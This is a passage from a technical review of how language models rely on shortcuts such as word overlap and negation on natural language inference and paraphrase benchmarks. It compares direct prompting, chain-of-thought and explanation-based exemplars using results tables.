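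Yuan and colleagues later added two LLaMA3 models, which show the change in answering habit more clearly.

| Model and shortcut | Direct | CoT | Balanced accuracy, direct → CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, lexical overlap | 84.3 / 89.2% | 63.5 / 96.1% | 86.8 → 79.8% |
| LLaMA3-8B, subsequence | 88.3 / 48.3% | 46.9 / 75.7% | 68.3 → 61.3% |
| LLaMA3-8B, constituent | 79.0 / 40.1% | 65.3 / 68.6% | 59.6 → 67.0% |
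| LLaMA3-70B, lexical overlap | 94.3 / 96.8% | 79.2 / 99.1% | 95.6 → 89.2% |
| LLaMA3-70B, subsequence | 99.7 / 39.9% | 93.9 / 58.2% | 69.8 → 76.1% |
| LLaMA3-70B, constituent | 83.9 / 11.1% | 48.5 / 71.6% | 47.5 → 60.1% |

Both models answered "entailment" less often, so all six non-entailed scores rose and all six entailed scores fell. The gain outweighed the loss in only three of the six comparisons. The constituent items again gained most. On the lexical overlap items, where both models had done well under direct prompting, the main effect was that they missed more true entailments.

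### Why lexical overlap is easier

Yuan and colleagues found that lexical overlap was the easiest of the three shortcuts for most models and the constituent shortcut was the hardest. Lexical overlap was not easier for BERT in 2019, and BERT still does badly on it. *UNMASK* (2026) again fine-tuned a standard BERT model on MNLI and reports an average score of 9.5% on the non-entailed lexical overlap items. GPT-4 scored 100% on items of this kind without reasoning.

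The construction of HANS suggests an explanation. In its lexical overlap cases, the hypothesis is never an unbroken stretch of the premise. For example, the premise "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" does not contain the string "the actor encouraged the lawyer". To reject that hypothesis, a model needs to identify who encouraged whom, and models that have learned to predict large amounts of text have constantly had to use word order and the passive.

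Indirect evidence suggests that models register word order while they read, before they write any reasoning. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measured how closely two models' internal representations agree on which sentences are similar. On one scale, agreement was 0.47 when both models received the same intact sentences, 0.44 when one model received paraphrases, and 0.22 when that model received the original words in scrambled order. Scrambling made little difference in the first layer, but its effect grew through the middle of the network. Early layers thus seem to reflect mostly which words are present, while later ones also reflect their order. The experiment doesn't test whether a model uses word order when it judges an inference.

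In subsequence items, the hypothesis appears word for word in the premise. "The authors in front of the senators contacted the artists" contains the sentence "the senators contacted the artists", but "the senators" belongs to the phrase describing where the authors are standing. Written reasoning helps only if it analyzes this structure correctly. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, Gemini-Pro was given the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and the hypothesis "The professor recommended the bankers". Its analysis described the two sentences as "syntactically identical", and it wrongly answered "entailment".

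Constituent items instead require the model to notice that the premise leaves the truth of a clause open. In "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited", the word "unless" alone leaves open whether the president saw the professor. If the model discusses this word in its analysis, the deciding fact appears just before the label. This may be why CoT helped more often here than with subsequence items, although Yuan and colleagues did not test that explanation.

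### Simple inferences and embedded clauses

Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, studied the same difficulty with more varied sentences. They began with inferences that people find trivial, such as from "A balloon hit a light post" to "Something hit a light post". They then placed the premise inside a larger sentence. "She realized that a balloon hit a light post" still entails the hypothesis, because "realized" presupposes that the clause after it is true. Linguists call such expressions presupposition triggers. "I suspect a balloon hit a light post" leaves the hypothesis open, because "suspect" is non-factive, meaning that it implies neither the truth nor the falsity of the clause after it.

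They used 23 presupposition triggers and 23 non-factive expressions with three types of inference:

- A pronoun such as "something" replaces a noun phrase, and the inference is valid.
- A more general or more specific term replaces another, and the inference is valid. For example, "blue and purple pansies" becomes "pansies".
- A similar replacement makes the inference invalid, as when "a dress" becomes "a long dress".

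Another test dropped adverbs such as "allegedly" from the premise, which also makes the inference invalid. This test used only the presupposition triggers, because "I guess he allegedly worked all night" expresses uncertainty twice. Three annotators labelled 100 items of each kind, and their majority answers were right 97.6% of the time.

Under direct prompting, a June 2023 version of GPT-4 accepted all 100 pronoun inferences when the premise stood alone. It still accepted 97% when the premise followed a non-factive expression, which made every inference invalid. An earlier version of GPT-4 was right on 45% of those invalid items. Both versions did much worse than GPT-4 did on the non-entailed constituent items in Shortcut Suite, where it scored 80%, so success on the HANS templates doesn't guarantee success with other words that cancel an entailment.

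Basmov and colleagues tested CoT on only one model, a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo. They added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt and asked for a one-word answer in a second step. The table gives accuracy under direct prompting, then under CoT, with the correct label in brackets.

| Inference | Premise alone | After a presupposition trigger | After a non-factive expression |
|---|---|---|---|
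| Pronoun replaces a noun phrase | 53 → 7% (entailment) | 72 → 8% (entailment) | 40 → 99% (neutral) |
| Valid change of a general or specific term | 43 → 44% (entailment) | 56 → 26% (entailment) | 30 → 78% (neutral) |
| Invalid change of a general or specific term | 42 → 53% (neutral) | 29 → 56% (neutral) | 22 → 58% (neutral) |
| Uncertainty adverb dropped | 9 → 47% (neutral) | 8 → 52% (neutral) | not tested |

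The model had mostly stopped distinguishing "suspect" and similar words from presupposition triggers. It answered "neutral" to 91% of the pronoun items after presupposition triggers, even though the inference was valid there, so the 99% in the first row doesn't show that it understood words like "suspect".

Average accuracy over the eleven groups rose from 37% to 48% with CoT, partly because the correct label is "neutral" in seven of them. If neutral and contradiction are merged, as in HANS, and the two resulting labels are weighted equally, balanced accuracy works out to 47.5% for direct prompting and 45.5% for CoT. As with LLaMA2-Chat-13B, CoT mainly changed how often the model gave each label. Basmov and colleagues also describe the improvement as one-sided.

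This may not be a general effect of reasoning. In Shortcut Suite, GPT-3.5-Turbo instead answered "entailment" slightly more often under CoT on all three shortcuts. The two experiments used different sentences and prompts, and perhaps different versions of the model. Prompt wording alone also had large effects. When Basmov and colleagues rephrased their direct prompt without changing its meaning, accuracy rose from 43% to 68% on the valid changes of term but fell from 42% to 8% on the invalid ones.

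Word overlap does not explain the pattern under direct prompting very well. A premise shares a larger proportion of its words with the hypothesis when it stands alone than when it is inside a longer sentence, but GPT-3.5-Turbo answered "entailment" more often for most of the longer sentences. Basmov and colleagues also tried some HANS items and saw little sign that overlap pushed the model toward "entailment", though they give no figures. GPT-3.5-Turbo's fairly good scores on lexical overlap in Shortcut Suite are compatible with that observation.

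### Scrambled paraphrases

Word overlap can also mislead a model that has to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) is a 2019 test of this by Zhang, Baldridge and He. As the name indicates, scrambling the words of one sentence produces another with much the same vocabulary but possibly a different meaning. A model that answers "paraphrase" whenever the words match gets a pair like "The lawyer advised the actor" and "The actor advised the lawyer" wrong.

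Yuan and colleagues compared PAWS with Quora Question Pairs, an ordinary dataset for identifying duplicate questions. They used only direct prompting, so the scores do not show whether reasoning helps.

| Model | Quora Question Pairs | PAWS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.7% | 64.2% | −9.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 81.2% | 74.3% | −6.9 |
| Gemini-Pro | 75.9% | 47.4% | −28.5 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 61.6% | 49.5% | −12.1 |
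| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 73.8% | 50.0% | −23.8 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 71.7% | 52.0% | −19.7 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 64.9% | 49.6% | −15.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.6% | 49.6% | −3.0 |

Every model did worse on PAWS, and Yuan and colleagues also found more "duplicate" answers there, as one would expect from an overlap shortcut. The scores aren't split by label, so we can't tell from them whether the models discriminate poorly or just tend to say "duplicate".

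Gemini-Pro rejected 97.7% of the false entailments among the lexical overlap items in HANS but scored only 47.4% on PAWS. This may be because HANS uses a small vocabulary and a few sentence patterns, which makes a change in who did what easy to detect. The tasks also differ. Whether two questions are duplicates is partly a matter of judgment, and GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-3.5-Turbo even on the ordinary pairs.

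### Nested clauses and newer reasoning models

The models in Shortcut Suite reasoned only because the prompt asked them to. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) compared newer models with their thinking switched on and off, using questions about sentences with nested clauses. The task resembles the subsequence items of HANS because the model must work out which noun goes with which verb, but the shortcut is plausibility instead of word overlap. In the title's example, the cat chases the dog, but a model that relies on what usually happens will answer that the dog chases the cat.

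On the easiest questions at the fourth of six levels of complexity, Claude with thinking off scored 87.0% when the sentences were plausible and 53.0% when they were implausible. With thinking on, it scored 97.4% and 93.4%, so the gap shrank from 34 points to 4. This is a much clearer reduction in a shortcut than most of the changes under zero-shot CoT in Shortcut Suite.

Thinking did not make every model less dependent on plausibility. Gemini and DeepSeek became more accurate overall, but they gained more on plausible sentences than on implausible ones. Even Claude did worse with thinking on some of the simplest sentences, where its accuracy on one group of questions about implausible sentences fell from 95.0% to 82.5%. On the hardest questions about highly complex sentences, the reasoning models were still only about 60% accurate.

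## Exemplars with written-out reasoning: when they help and when they hurt

Exemplars with written-out reasoning show the model what kind of analysis to write, which a zero-shot instruction to think does not. When Mueller and colleagues tested such exemplars on HANS, most models rejected fewer false entailments than with exemplars that gave only the answers.

### Reasoning that names grammatical roles

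The test used 600 HANS items, 100 for each combination of shortcut and label. Every prompt began with eight solved pairs from MNLI, then asked whether the hypothesis was "definitely true". The solved pairs had only a yes-or-no answer in one version, while in the other a short description of the two sentences' grammar came before each answer.

Mueller and colleagues tested six OpenAI models, two from Google (PaLM and Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM fine-tuned on instructions) and two from Meta (Llama 2 and CodeLlama, which is Llama 2 trained further on code). The table gives accuracy without and then with the written reasoning. The last column is calculated from the other two.

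| Model | Entailed items | Non-entailed items | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 (GPT-3) | 56 → 99% | 82 → 2% | 69.0 → 50.5% |
| code-davinci-002 | 92 → 97% | 81 → 59% | 86.5 → 78.0% |
| text-davinci-002 | 72 → 97% | 91 → 57% | 81.5 → 77.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 97 → 100% | 70 → 48% | 83.5 → 74.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82 → 8% | 39 → 9% | 60.5 → 8.5% |
| GPT-4 | 97 → 97% | 64 → 58% | 80.5 → 77.5% |
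| PaLM | 98 → 99% | 60 → 55% | 79.0 → 77.0% |
| Flan-PaLM | 100 → 100% | 39 → 46% | 69.5 → 73.0% |
| Llama 2 | 94 → 98% | 68 → 51% | 81.0 → 74.5% |
| CodeLlama | 89 → 68% | 69 → 79% | 79.0 → 73.5% |

Accuracy on the non-entailed items fell for eight models and rose for Flan-PaLM and CodeLlama. CodeLlama gained 10 points on these items but lost 21 points on the entailed items, so only Flan-PaLM improved in balanced accuracy.

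Much of the harm came from a change in how often the models answered "yes". For text-davinci-002, the score on non-entailed items fell by 34 points. Lower balanced accuracy accounts for only 4.5 of those points, and a rise in the entailment rate from 40.5% to 70% accounts for the other 29.5. Mueller and colleagues interpret such results as greater reliance on the overlap shortcuts. HANS alone can't confirm that, because every hypothesis in it reuses the premise's words. A model that had learned to write "yes" after any grammatical description would get the same scores as one that relied on word overlap.

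Some of the changes are also small enough to be chance. GPT-4's score on the 300 non-entailed items fell by 6 points. If the two runs are treated as independent, the standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{300} + \frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{300}} \approx 0.040$$

or 4 points, so the fall is about 1.5 standard errors. A comparison item by item would probably be more precise, since GPT-4 is likely to have given many of the same answers under both prompts, but it would require the individual answers. The changes for PaLM and Flan-PaLM are also less than two standard errors. The fall for text-davinci-002 is about ten.

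With reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 92% of the entailed items and 91% of the non-entailed items wrong. Neither the overlap shortcut nor guessing can explain this, since the shortcut gets every entailed item right and guessing gets about half of each type right. If the model had given a clear "yes" or "no" every time, it would have had to work out the correct label for most items and then state the opposite. More probably, its output often lacked an answer in the form the scoring expected, though Mueller and colleagues give no cause. Its 30-point drop in accuracy on the non-entailed items is therefore not evidence about shortcuts.

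### What the exemplars may teach

In the exemplar that Mueller and colleagues print, the premise is about regulations that will reduce air emissions, and the hypothesis is a shorter sentence with much the same meaning. The reasoning describes where each word appears, for example "Reduce is inside a clause in both sentences", and then gives the answer "Yes". It doesn't address whether the hypothesis could be false while the premise is true.

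Exemplars of this kind may teach a model to check whether the words have the same roles in both sentences, and to say "yes" if they do. This is an interpretation that Mueller and colleagues did not test, but it makes a different prediction for each shortcut:

- Matching roles should work on lexical overlap items, where the hypothesis typically changes who did what to whom.
- It should also work on subsequence items, provided that the model finds the right subject.
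- It should fail on constituent items. In "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist", the actor is the subject of "slept", exactly as in the hypothesis "The actor slept", but the premise doesn't say that he slept.

The next table gives averages over eight models. It excludes text-davinci-001, which answered "yes" to nearly every question when the exemplars included reasoning, and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

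| Shortcut | Entailed items | Non-entailed items | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 89 → 94% | 95 → 94% | 92 → 94% |
| Subsequence | 95 → 93% | 60 → 52% | 77 → 72% |
| Constituent | 93 → 97% | 48 → 24% | 71 → 61% |

The results for lexical overlap and constituent items match the predictions well. All eight models did worse on the non-entailed constituent items, where their average accuracy fell by half, but accuracy barely dropped with lexical overlap.

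The subsequence items fit this interpretation less well. Three OpenAI models and Llama 2 lost between 16 and 38 points on the non-entailed ones, so they must have either misidentified the subject or ignored their own analysis. An output printed in the paper contains both errors. For the premise "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and the hypothesis "The lawyer advised the actor", the analysis swaps the two sentences' verbs. It also names a different subject for each sentence, which should have led to "no", but the answer is "Yes". A better test of the interpretation would keep the same eight pairs and replace the grammatical description with a question about whether the hypothesis could still be false.

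Mueller and colleagues found a related problem when models turned statements into yes-or-no questions by moving a verb such as "have" to the front. The exemplars fitted two rules, "move the main auxiliary verb" and "move the first auxiliary verb", but only the rule about the main auxiliary is correct English. Written descriptions of the grammar tended to raise accuracy on new sentences that fitted both rules, but did not raise it on sentences where the rules give different results. In a second task, where models changed past-tense verbs to the present, the same kind of description lowered accuracy on both kinds of sentence.

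### Three exemplars in Shortcut Suite

Yuan and colleagues also tested exemplars with and without reasoning, using three random MNLI pairs and the labels entailment, neutral and contradiction. GPT-4 wrote the reasoning. The table compares balanced accuracy under the two kinds of prompt, which differ mainly in whether the exemplars include reasoning.

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
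|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.0 → 97.7% | 81.3 → 80.4% | 93.0 → 91.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0 → 80.3% | 57.3 → 69.3% | 53.0 → 56.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 94.1 → 75.3% | 65.5 → 61.0% | 63.1 → 62.3% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 70.9 → 56.5% | 56.4 → 54.0% | 44.5 → 53.2% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 73.0 → 61.6% | 49.9 → 45.9% | 52.3 → 51.6% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 51.8 → 72.2% | 51.5 → 61.0% | 50.6 → 58.7% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 50.0 → 52.2% | 50.0 → 52.2% | 50.0 → 53.4% |
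| Mistral-7B | 84.6 → 73.5% | 65.5 → 61.1% | 60.1 → 57.1% |

The average change was close to zero, with 10 gains and 14 losses. Accuracy on the non-entailed items alone rose by 7.5 points on average, which again makes the results look better than they are.

Where a model scored above 60% balanced accuracy with plain exemplars, adding reasoning lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons. Where it scored below 60%, reasoning raised the score in 9 of 12. LLaMA2-Chat-70B is the clearest example of a gain. With plain exemplars it answered "entailment" to more than 96% of the items, and with reasoning it rejected many of the non-entailed items while still accepting most of the entailed ones. Gemini-Pro did very well on lexical overlap with plain exemplars, but reasoning reduced its score on non-entailed items from 92.9% to 64.5%.

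Chance may exaggerate this pattern. Three random exemplars can raise or lower a score by luck, and drawing new ones for the prompts with reasoning would tend to bring extreme scores back toward the middle. Still, the results of Mueller and colleagues fit the pattern. All ten of their models scored above 60% with plain exemplars, and nine of them did worse when the exemplars included reasoning.

In the test of GPT-3.5-Turbo described earlier, exemplars from the shortcut test sets also undid the harm from MNLI exemplars, even without written-out reasoning. The table adds the other two shortcuts and the MNLI exemplars with reasoning.

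| Prompt for GPT-3.5-Turbo | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemplars, no reasoning | 76.7% | 58.5% | 53.9% |
| MNLI exemplars, no reasoning | 66.0% | 57.3% | 53.0% |
| MNLI exemplars with reasoning | 80.3% | 69.3% | 56.0% |
| Exemplars from the shortcut's own test set, no reasoning | 88.3% | 69.0% | 58.7% |

On two shortcuts, exemplars that resemble the test items worked about as well for this model as MNLI exemplars with reasoning, and on lexical overlap they worked better. Nobody tested the two kinds of exemplars together, so it is unclear whether the gains would add up. Exemplars from the test set also reveal something about its templates, as HANS-like training data did for BERT. A user who doesn't know which shortcut to expect could not choose such exemplars.

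### Why GPT-4 scored 88% in one study and 35% in the other

The results differ most for GPT-4 on the non-entailed constituent items. With exemplars and reasoning, it got 88% of them right in Shortcut Suite and 35% in the test by Mueller and colleagues. Most of this gap was there without any reasoning, so the role descriptions probably don't account for most of it. The table gives accuracy on non-entailed items, without and then with reasoning.

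| Shortcut | Mueller: eight exemplars, yes-or-no question | Shortcut Suite: three exemplars, three-way question |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 94 → 92% | 99.3 → 100.0% |
| Subsequence | 48 → 46% | 71.3 → 66.0% |
| Constituent | 49 → 35% | 92.0 → 88.0% |

On the constituent items, the two studies' results differ by 43 points with plain exemplars and by 53 points with exemplars that include reasoning. The type of reasoning can explain at most the extra 10 points. That increase is uncertain, because its standard error is about 8 points if Shortcut Suite used 150 items per label for GPT-4. In both studies, reasoning made GPT-4 slightly worse on these items.

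Sampling error in the test items can't explain the gap either. With 100 items in one study and probably 150 in the other, a difference of 53 points is almost ten standard errors. The remaining possible explanations are differences in the question, the exemplars and the model.

The question format is a plausible cause. Most non-entailed constituent items leave the hypothesis open, and the three-way format has a "neutral" option for this. In the yes-or-no format, the model has to answer "no" when asked whether it is definitely true that the actor slept, which could sound like a claim that he didn't sleep. Lexical overlap items raise this problem less often, because the premise usually describes a different event and "no" is the natural reply. The differences without reasoning follow this order, at 5 points for lexical overlap, 23 for subsequence and 43 for constituent items. Having three options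 also raises the expected score from guessing on non-entailed items, as noted earlier.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's results complicate this explanation because they were similar in both studies, despite the different questions. With plain exemplars, it got 9% and 9.3% of the non-entailed constituent items right, and its subsequence scores were 27% and 23.3%. If the three-way question helped GPT-4, it did so only because GPT-4 could already recognise when a premise left the hypothesis undecided, given a suitable label for that case.

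The two studies may also have used different versions of GPT-4. Mueller and colleagues used the March 2023 snapshot, while Yuan and colleagues say only that they used GPT-4. The version could matter, since two versions of GPT-4 scored 42 points apart when Basmov and colleagues tested them on inferences that a word like "suspect" makes invalid, a problem similar to the constituent items. The version, the question and the choice of exemplars may all have affected the published scores, which do not separate their effects. Separating them would require testing both questions and both sets of exemplars on one version of the model.

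A simpler explanation for the studies' opposite conclusions about CoT is that they compare different prompts. Yuan and colleagues cite gains on non-entailed items from a zero-shot instruction to reason over a direct prompt, with no exemplars in either. Mueller and colleagues compare two prompts that both contain eight exemplars. When both prompts contain exemplars and the score covers both labels, the Shortcut Suite results no longer show a general benefit from reasoning. As in Mueller and colleagues' results, models that do well with plain exemplars tend to get worse when reasoning is added. But Shortcut Suite also includes several models that plain exemplars had led to answer "entailment" almost every time. Their accuracy had little room to fall, and reasoning helped most of them.

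### Explanations that justify the label

The reasoning in an exemplar can also explain why the label is correct. This is the idea of X-ICL, in which ICL stands for in-context learning, the use of exemplars without changing the model's weights. It comes from He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*. In the version that worked best, a language model writes the explanations:

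1. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-Turbo) receives one solved pair for each label, together with an explanation that a person wrote, as samples.
2. It then receives the eight pairs that will serve as exemplars, with their correct labels, and writes a short explanation for each.
3. The tested model sees the eight pairs with these explanations and labels. For a new pair, it writes its own explanation and then a label.

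He et al. tested the method on HANS, with exemplars from SNLI, and on PAWS, with exemplars from Quora Question Pairs. They repeated each experiment with four different sets of eight exemplars and compared the method with three alternatives: no explanations, explanations that people wrote, and explanations that ChatGPT wrote without seeing any samples. The table gives accuracy on HANS, then on PAWS.

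| Model | No explanations | Human-written | ChatGPT without samples | ChatGPT with samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 54.0 / 68.3% | 56.0 / 66.4% | 51.8 / 64.7% | 58.2 / 72.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 71.0 / 57.7% | 64.3 / 61.4% | 72.7 / 59.1% | 77.4 / 61.5% |
| Vicuna 30B | 69.4 / 69.7% | 62.9 / 63.4% | 61.4 / 61.8% | 74.5 / 70.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 65.7 / 44.5% | 65.2 / 42.6% | 64.0 / 37.8% | 73.3 / 46.5% |
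| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 72.4 / 42.9% | 71.0 / 53.4% | 71.6 / 51.2% | 76.0 / 54.0% |

Human-written explanations lowered accuracy on HANS for four of the five models, though the loss was at most 1.4 points for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. When ChatGPT had samples to follow, its explanations raised accuracy by an average of 5.4 points, with gains for all five models. Llama 2's gain of 7.6 points is uncertain because its score varied widely across sets of exemplars.

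One of the human explanations, "The boy peers out of a window, so the boy looks out the window," only joins the premise and the hypothesis with "so". He and colleagues found, on a different test set, that models given explanations of this kind mostly copied the two sentences instead of explaining anything. This is a particular problem on HANS, where an item fits the pattern whether or not the premise entails the hypothesis ("The senator near the lawyer danced, so the lawyer danced"). It may be why accuracy fell, although He and colleagues did not check the explanations on HANS.

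Model-written explanations do not always help. When ChatGPT wrote explanations without seeing samples, they lowered the HANS score for four of the five models. He et al. attribute this to the explanations' length. When they asked for shorter ones, average accuracy over all their test sets rose from 46.4% to 56.2% for Mistral and from 58.8% to 63.4% for Vicuna. Scores also depended on which model wrote the explanations. When all three writing models were given samples, Vicuna scored 74.5% on HANS with ChatGPT's explanations, 67.4% with Llama 2's and 55.5% with its own, compared with 69.4% with none.

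The content of the explanations also has an effect beyond that of the extra text. When He and colleagues shuffled ChatGPT's explanations so that each accompanied the wrong pair, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than with no explanations on the test sets they report. People's preferences did not reliably predict which explanations would help. Three of four raters preferred ChatGPT's explanations, some of which it had written without samples, to the human ones.

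He and colleagues do not report HANS scores separately for each label. Overall accuracy equals balanced accuracy when the two labels are equally common, so this is less of a problem than reporting a score for the non-entailed items alone would be. But we can't tell from the overall scores whether a model accepted more true entailments or rejected more false ones, so they can't establish that it relied less on overlap.

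### A reason for every label

In X-ICL, the model writes one explanation and then a label. If the explanation begins by defending "entailment", the label will probably follow. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, propose a variant called X²-ICL, in which the model has to argue for every possible label before choosing:

1. For each of the eight exemplars, GPT-4o writes three explanations, one as if the label were entailment, one as if it were neutral and one as if it were contradiction.
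2. The exemplar in the prompt contains the pair, all three explanations and the correct label.
3. An instruction tells the tested model to explore the reasoning behind all the labels and to "select the label that has the most valid reasoning".
4. For a new pair, the model writes three explanations of its own and then a label.

In the notation used earlier for CoT, the single analysis *r* becomes three analyses, one for each label:

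$$p(r_E, r_N, r_C, l \mid P, x) = p(r_E, r_N, r_C \mid P, x) \cdot p(l \mid P, x, r_E, r_N, r_C)$$

When the model predicts the label *l*, its context contains an argument for entailment and one against it. For "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist", a good argument for "neutral" would have to mention the word "if".

Honda and Oka compared plain exemplars, X-ICL and X²-ICL on five models, using up to 500 items from each test set and four draws of exemplars and items. Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-8B are small open models. DeepSeek-R1-8B is a version of Llama trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

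| Model | HANS: plain / X-ICL / X²-ICL | PAWS: plain / X-ICL / X²-ICL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1 / 86.4 / 88.9% | 65.2 / 63.8 / 70.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.9 / 87.8 / 88.4% | 65.2 / 64.6 / 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.1 / 78.3 / 85.4% | 58.1 / 56.3 / 66.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 81.0 / 84.1 / 84.5% | 69.5 / 68.2 / 75.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 74.7 / 78.5 / 81.7% | 48.6 / 46.6 / 42.0% |

X²-ICL has the highest HANS score for every model, but for GPT-4o all three methods are within 2.5 points. The standard deviations over the four draws are between 1.0 and 2.5 points, so X²-ICL is not clearly better for GPT-4o. The lower a model's score with plain exemplars, the more it gained from X²-ICL, from 0.8 points for GPT-4o to 12.4 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In Shortcut Suite, too, reasoning mostly helped models that did badly without it. With X²-ICL, however, the stronger models did not lose points, perhaps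 because the exemplars contained arguments about whether the hypothesis was true, as well as arguments for the other labels.

On PAWS, which uses scrambled words to test the overlap shortcut in paraphrases, X-ICL lowered accuracy slightly for all five models. X²-ICL raised it by 4.6 to 8.3 points for four of them and lowered it by 6.6 points for DeepSeek-R1-8B. Phi-4 gained 6.5 points on PAWS but lost 10.4 on the ordinary Quora pairs, and GPT-4o gained 5.7 and lost 4.8. These scores are not split by label either, so some of the gain could come from models becoming more reluctant to call two questions duplicates, without getting better at telling them apart. Honda and Oka instead suggest that the generated explanations draw the model away from the patterns of the ordinary data.

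Honda and Oka also tested whether GPT-4o needed worked explanations at all, using Adversarial NLI (ANLI) rather than HANS. People wrote ANLI's items to fool earlier models, over three rounds of data collection.

| Prompt for GPT-4o | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ICL | 75.6% | 63.9% | 65.1% |
| Plain exemplars and "Let's think step by step" | 74.9% | 65.6% | 66.0% |
| Plain exemplars and an instruction to explore reasons for each label | 74.4% | 65.6% | 65.7% |
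| X²-ICL | 77.4% | 67.6% | 67.7% |

GPT-4o did about as well with a short instruction to think as with eight worked explanations, so it seems to have learned little from seeing a single line of reasoning for each pair. Asking it to consider every label didn't help further, because without an example to imitate it often wrote an ordinary step-by-step analysis instead. The three-explanation exemplars did get it to argue for each label, and accuracy rose by about 2 points over the short instruction. However, on SNLI, the average prompt grew from 366 tokens with plain exemplars to 1,240 with X²-ICL, and the average output grew from 3 tokens to 120.

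## Negation words

The negation shortcut makes a model more likely to predict "contradiction" when the hypothesis contains a word such as "not", which crowd workers often used to write contradictions, whereas the word-overlap shortcuts favour "entailment". In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) examined 100 errors by one of the best MNLI models of the time and attributed 13% to negation and 29% to word overlap. In one case, the premise was that enthusiasm for a Broadway show "dwindles", and the hypothesis was that the show "is no longer enthusiastically attended". The model answered "contradiction", although the premise entails the hypothesis.

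### A clause that leaves the label unchanged

To test for the shortcut on a larger scale, Naik and colleagues added "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis in MNLI's development set. "The country's history has been turbulent" became "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true". The added clause *t* is a tautology, meaning that it is true in every situation, so the longer hypothesis is true exactly when the original hypothesis *h* is true:

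$$h \land t \equiv h$$

Adding *t* to the hypothesis *h* doesn't change the correct label, because *t* is always true. If the premise makes *h* true, "*h* and *t*" is true. If it makes *h* false, the longer sentence is false, and if it leaves *h* open, the longer sentence is open. A model that always followed the negation shortcut would answer "contradiction" to every item and score about 33%.

Adding a clause with a negation word to the end of a sentence lowered the average accuracy of six models from 70.5% to 47.2% on items from the same genres as the training data. But a strange clause may confuse a model whether or not it contains a negation. Naik and colleagues also tested the clause "and true is true", which they intended as a test of word overlap but which also works as a control. Average accuracy with that clause was 53.3%, so about three quarters of the loss occurred without any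 negation word.

The types of error also give little evidence that the models used the negation shortcut. The models wrongly answered "neutral" more often than on the original items, but not "contradiction". Naik and colleagues suggest that this happened because the extra words made the hypothesis less similar to the premise. For these models, the test seems to have measured reliance on word overlap more than reliance on negation.

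Training on the added clause helped only with that clause. One simple model's accuracy rose from 51.4% to 68.9% after it trained on examples ending in "and false is not true", but it scored 49.0% when the clause was "green is not red". *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases* (2020) points out that the original test's only negation word is "not", so it can't detect a model that reacts to other words common in contradictions.

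### Shortcut Suite with and without reasoning

Yuan and colleagues used more varied clauses in Shortcut Suite. They took 3,000 MNLI items, 1,000 for each label, and added one of six clauses, chosen at random, to each hypothesis. Three of the clauses use "not", as in "and green is not red", and one states that no square is a circle.

The other two, "and nothing comes from nothing" and "and history never change", are not strictly tautologies. A careful reader could say that the premise does not establish whether history changes, and so change the label from entailment to neutral. This affects only entailed items, because adding a claim that the premise leaves open does not change a contradiction label and normally does not change a neutral one. A third of the items are entailed and about a third of those contain one of these clauses, so the disputed labels can account for at most about 11 points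 of lost accuracy.

Shortcut Suite also has a position set, in which a clause without negation, such as "and red is red", appears five times in a row at the start or end of the premise or hypothesis. This set can serve as a control for distraction. Each table cell gives accuracy under direct prompting, then under zero-shot CoT. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Standard set | Position set | Negation set |
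|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 → 81.3% | 67.4 → 75.2% | 54.3 → 58.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7 → 64.7% | 43.3 → 54.0% | 39.8 → 51.5% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 → 72.7% | 56.2 → 58.2% | 53.1 → 65.2% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 54.3 → 56.3% | 55.4 → 52.0% | 54.6 → 49.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.4 → 69.6% | 40.5 → 49.9% | 38.1 → 46.3% |
| Average of all eight models | 57.8 → 62.7% | 48.8 → 54.1% | 45.4 → 51.3% |

Zero-shot CoT raised average accuracy by 5 to 6 points on all three sets, so the added clauses still lowered accuracy about as much as they did without it. Gemini-Pro was an exception, gaining 12 points on the negation set while losing accuracy on the standard set.

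GPT-4's score was 31 points lower with the negated clauses than on the standard set under direct prompting, and 23 points lower under CoT. About half of that 8-point difference comes from its lower standard-set score under CoT. Its negation-set score rose by 4 points, which could be chance if GPT-4 answered only 300 items, as it seems to have done for each HANS shortcut under CoT.

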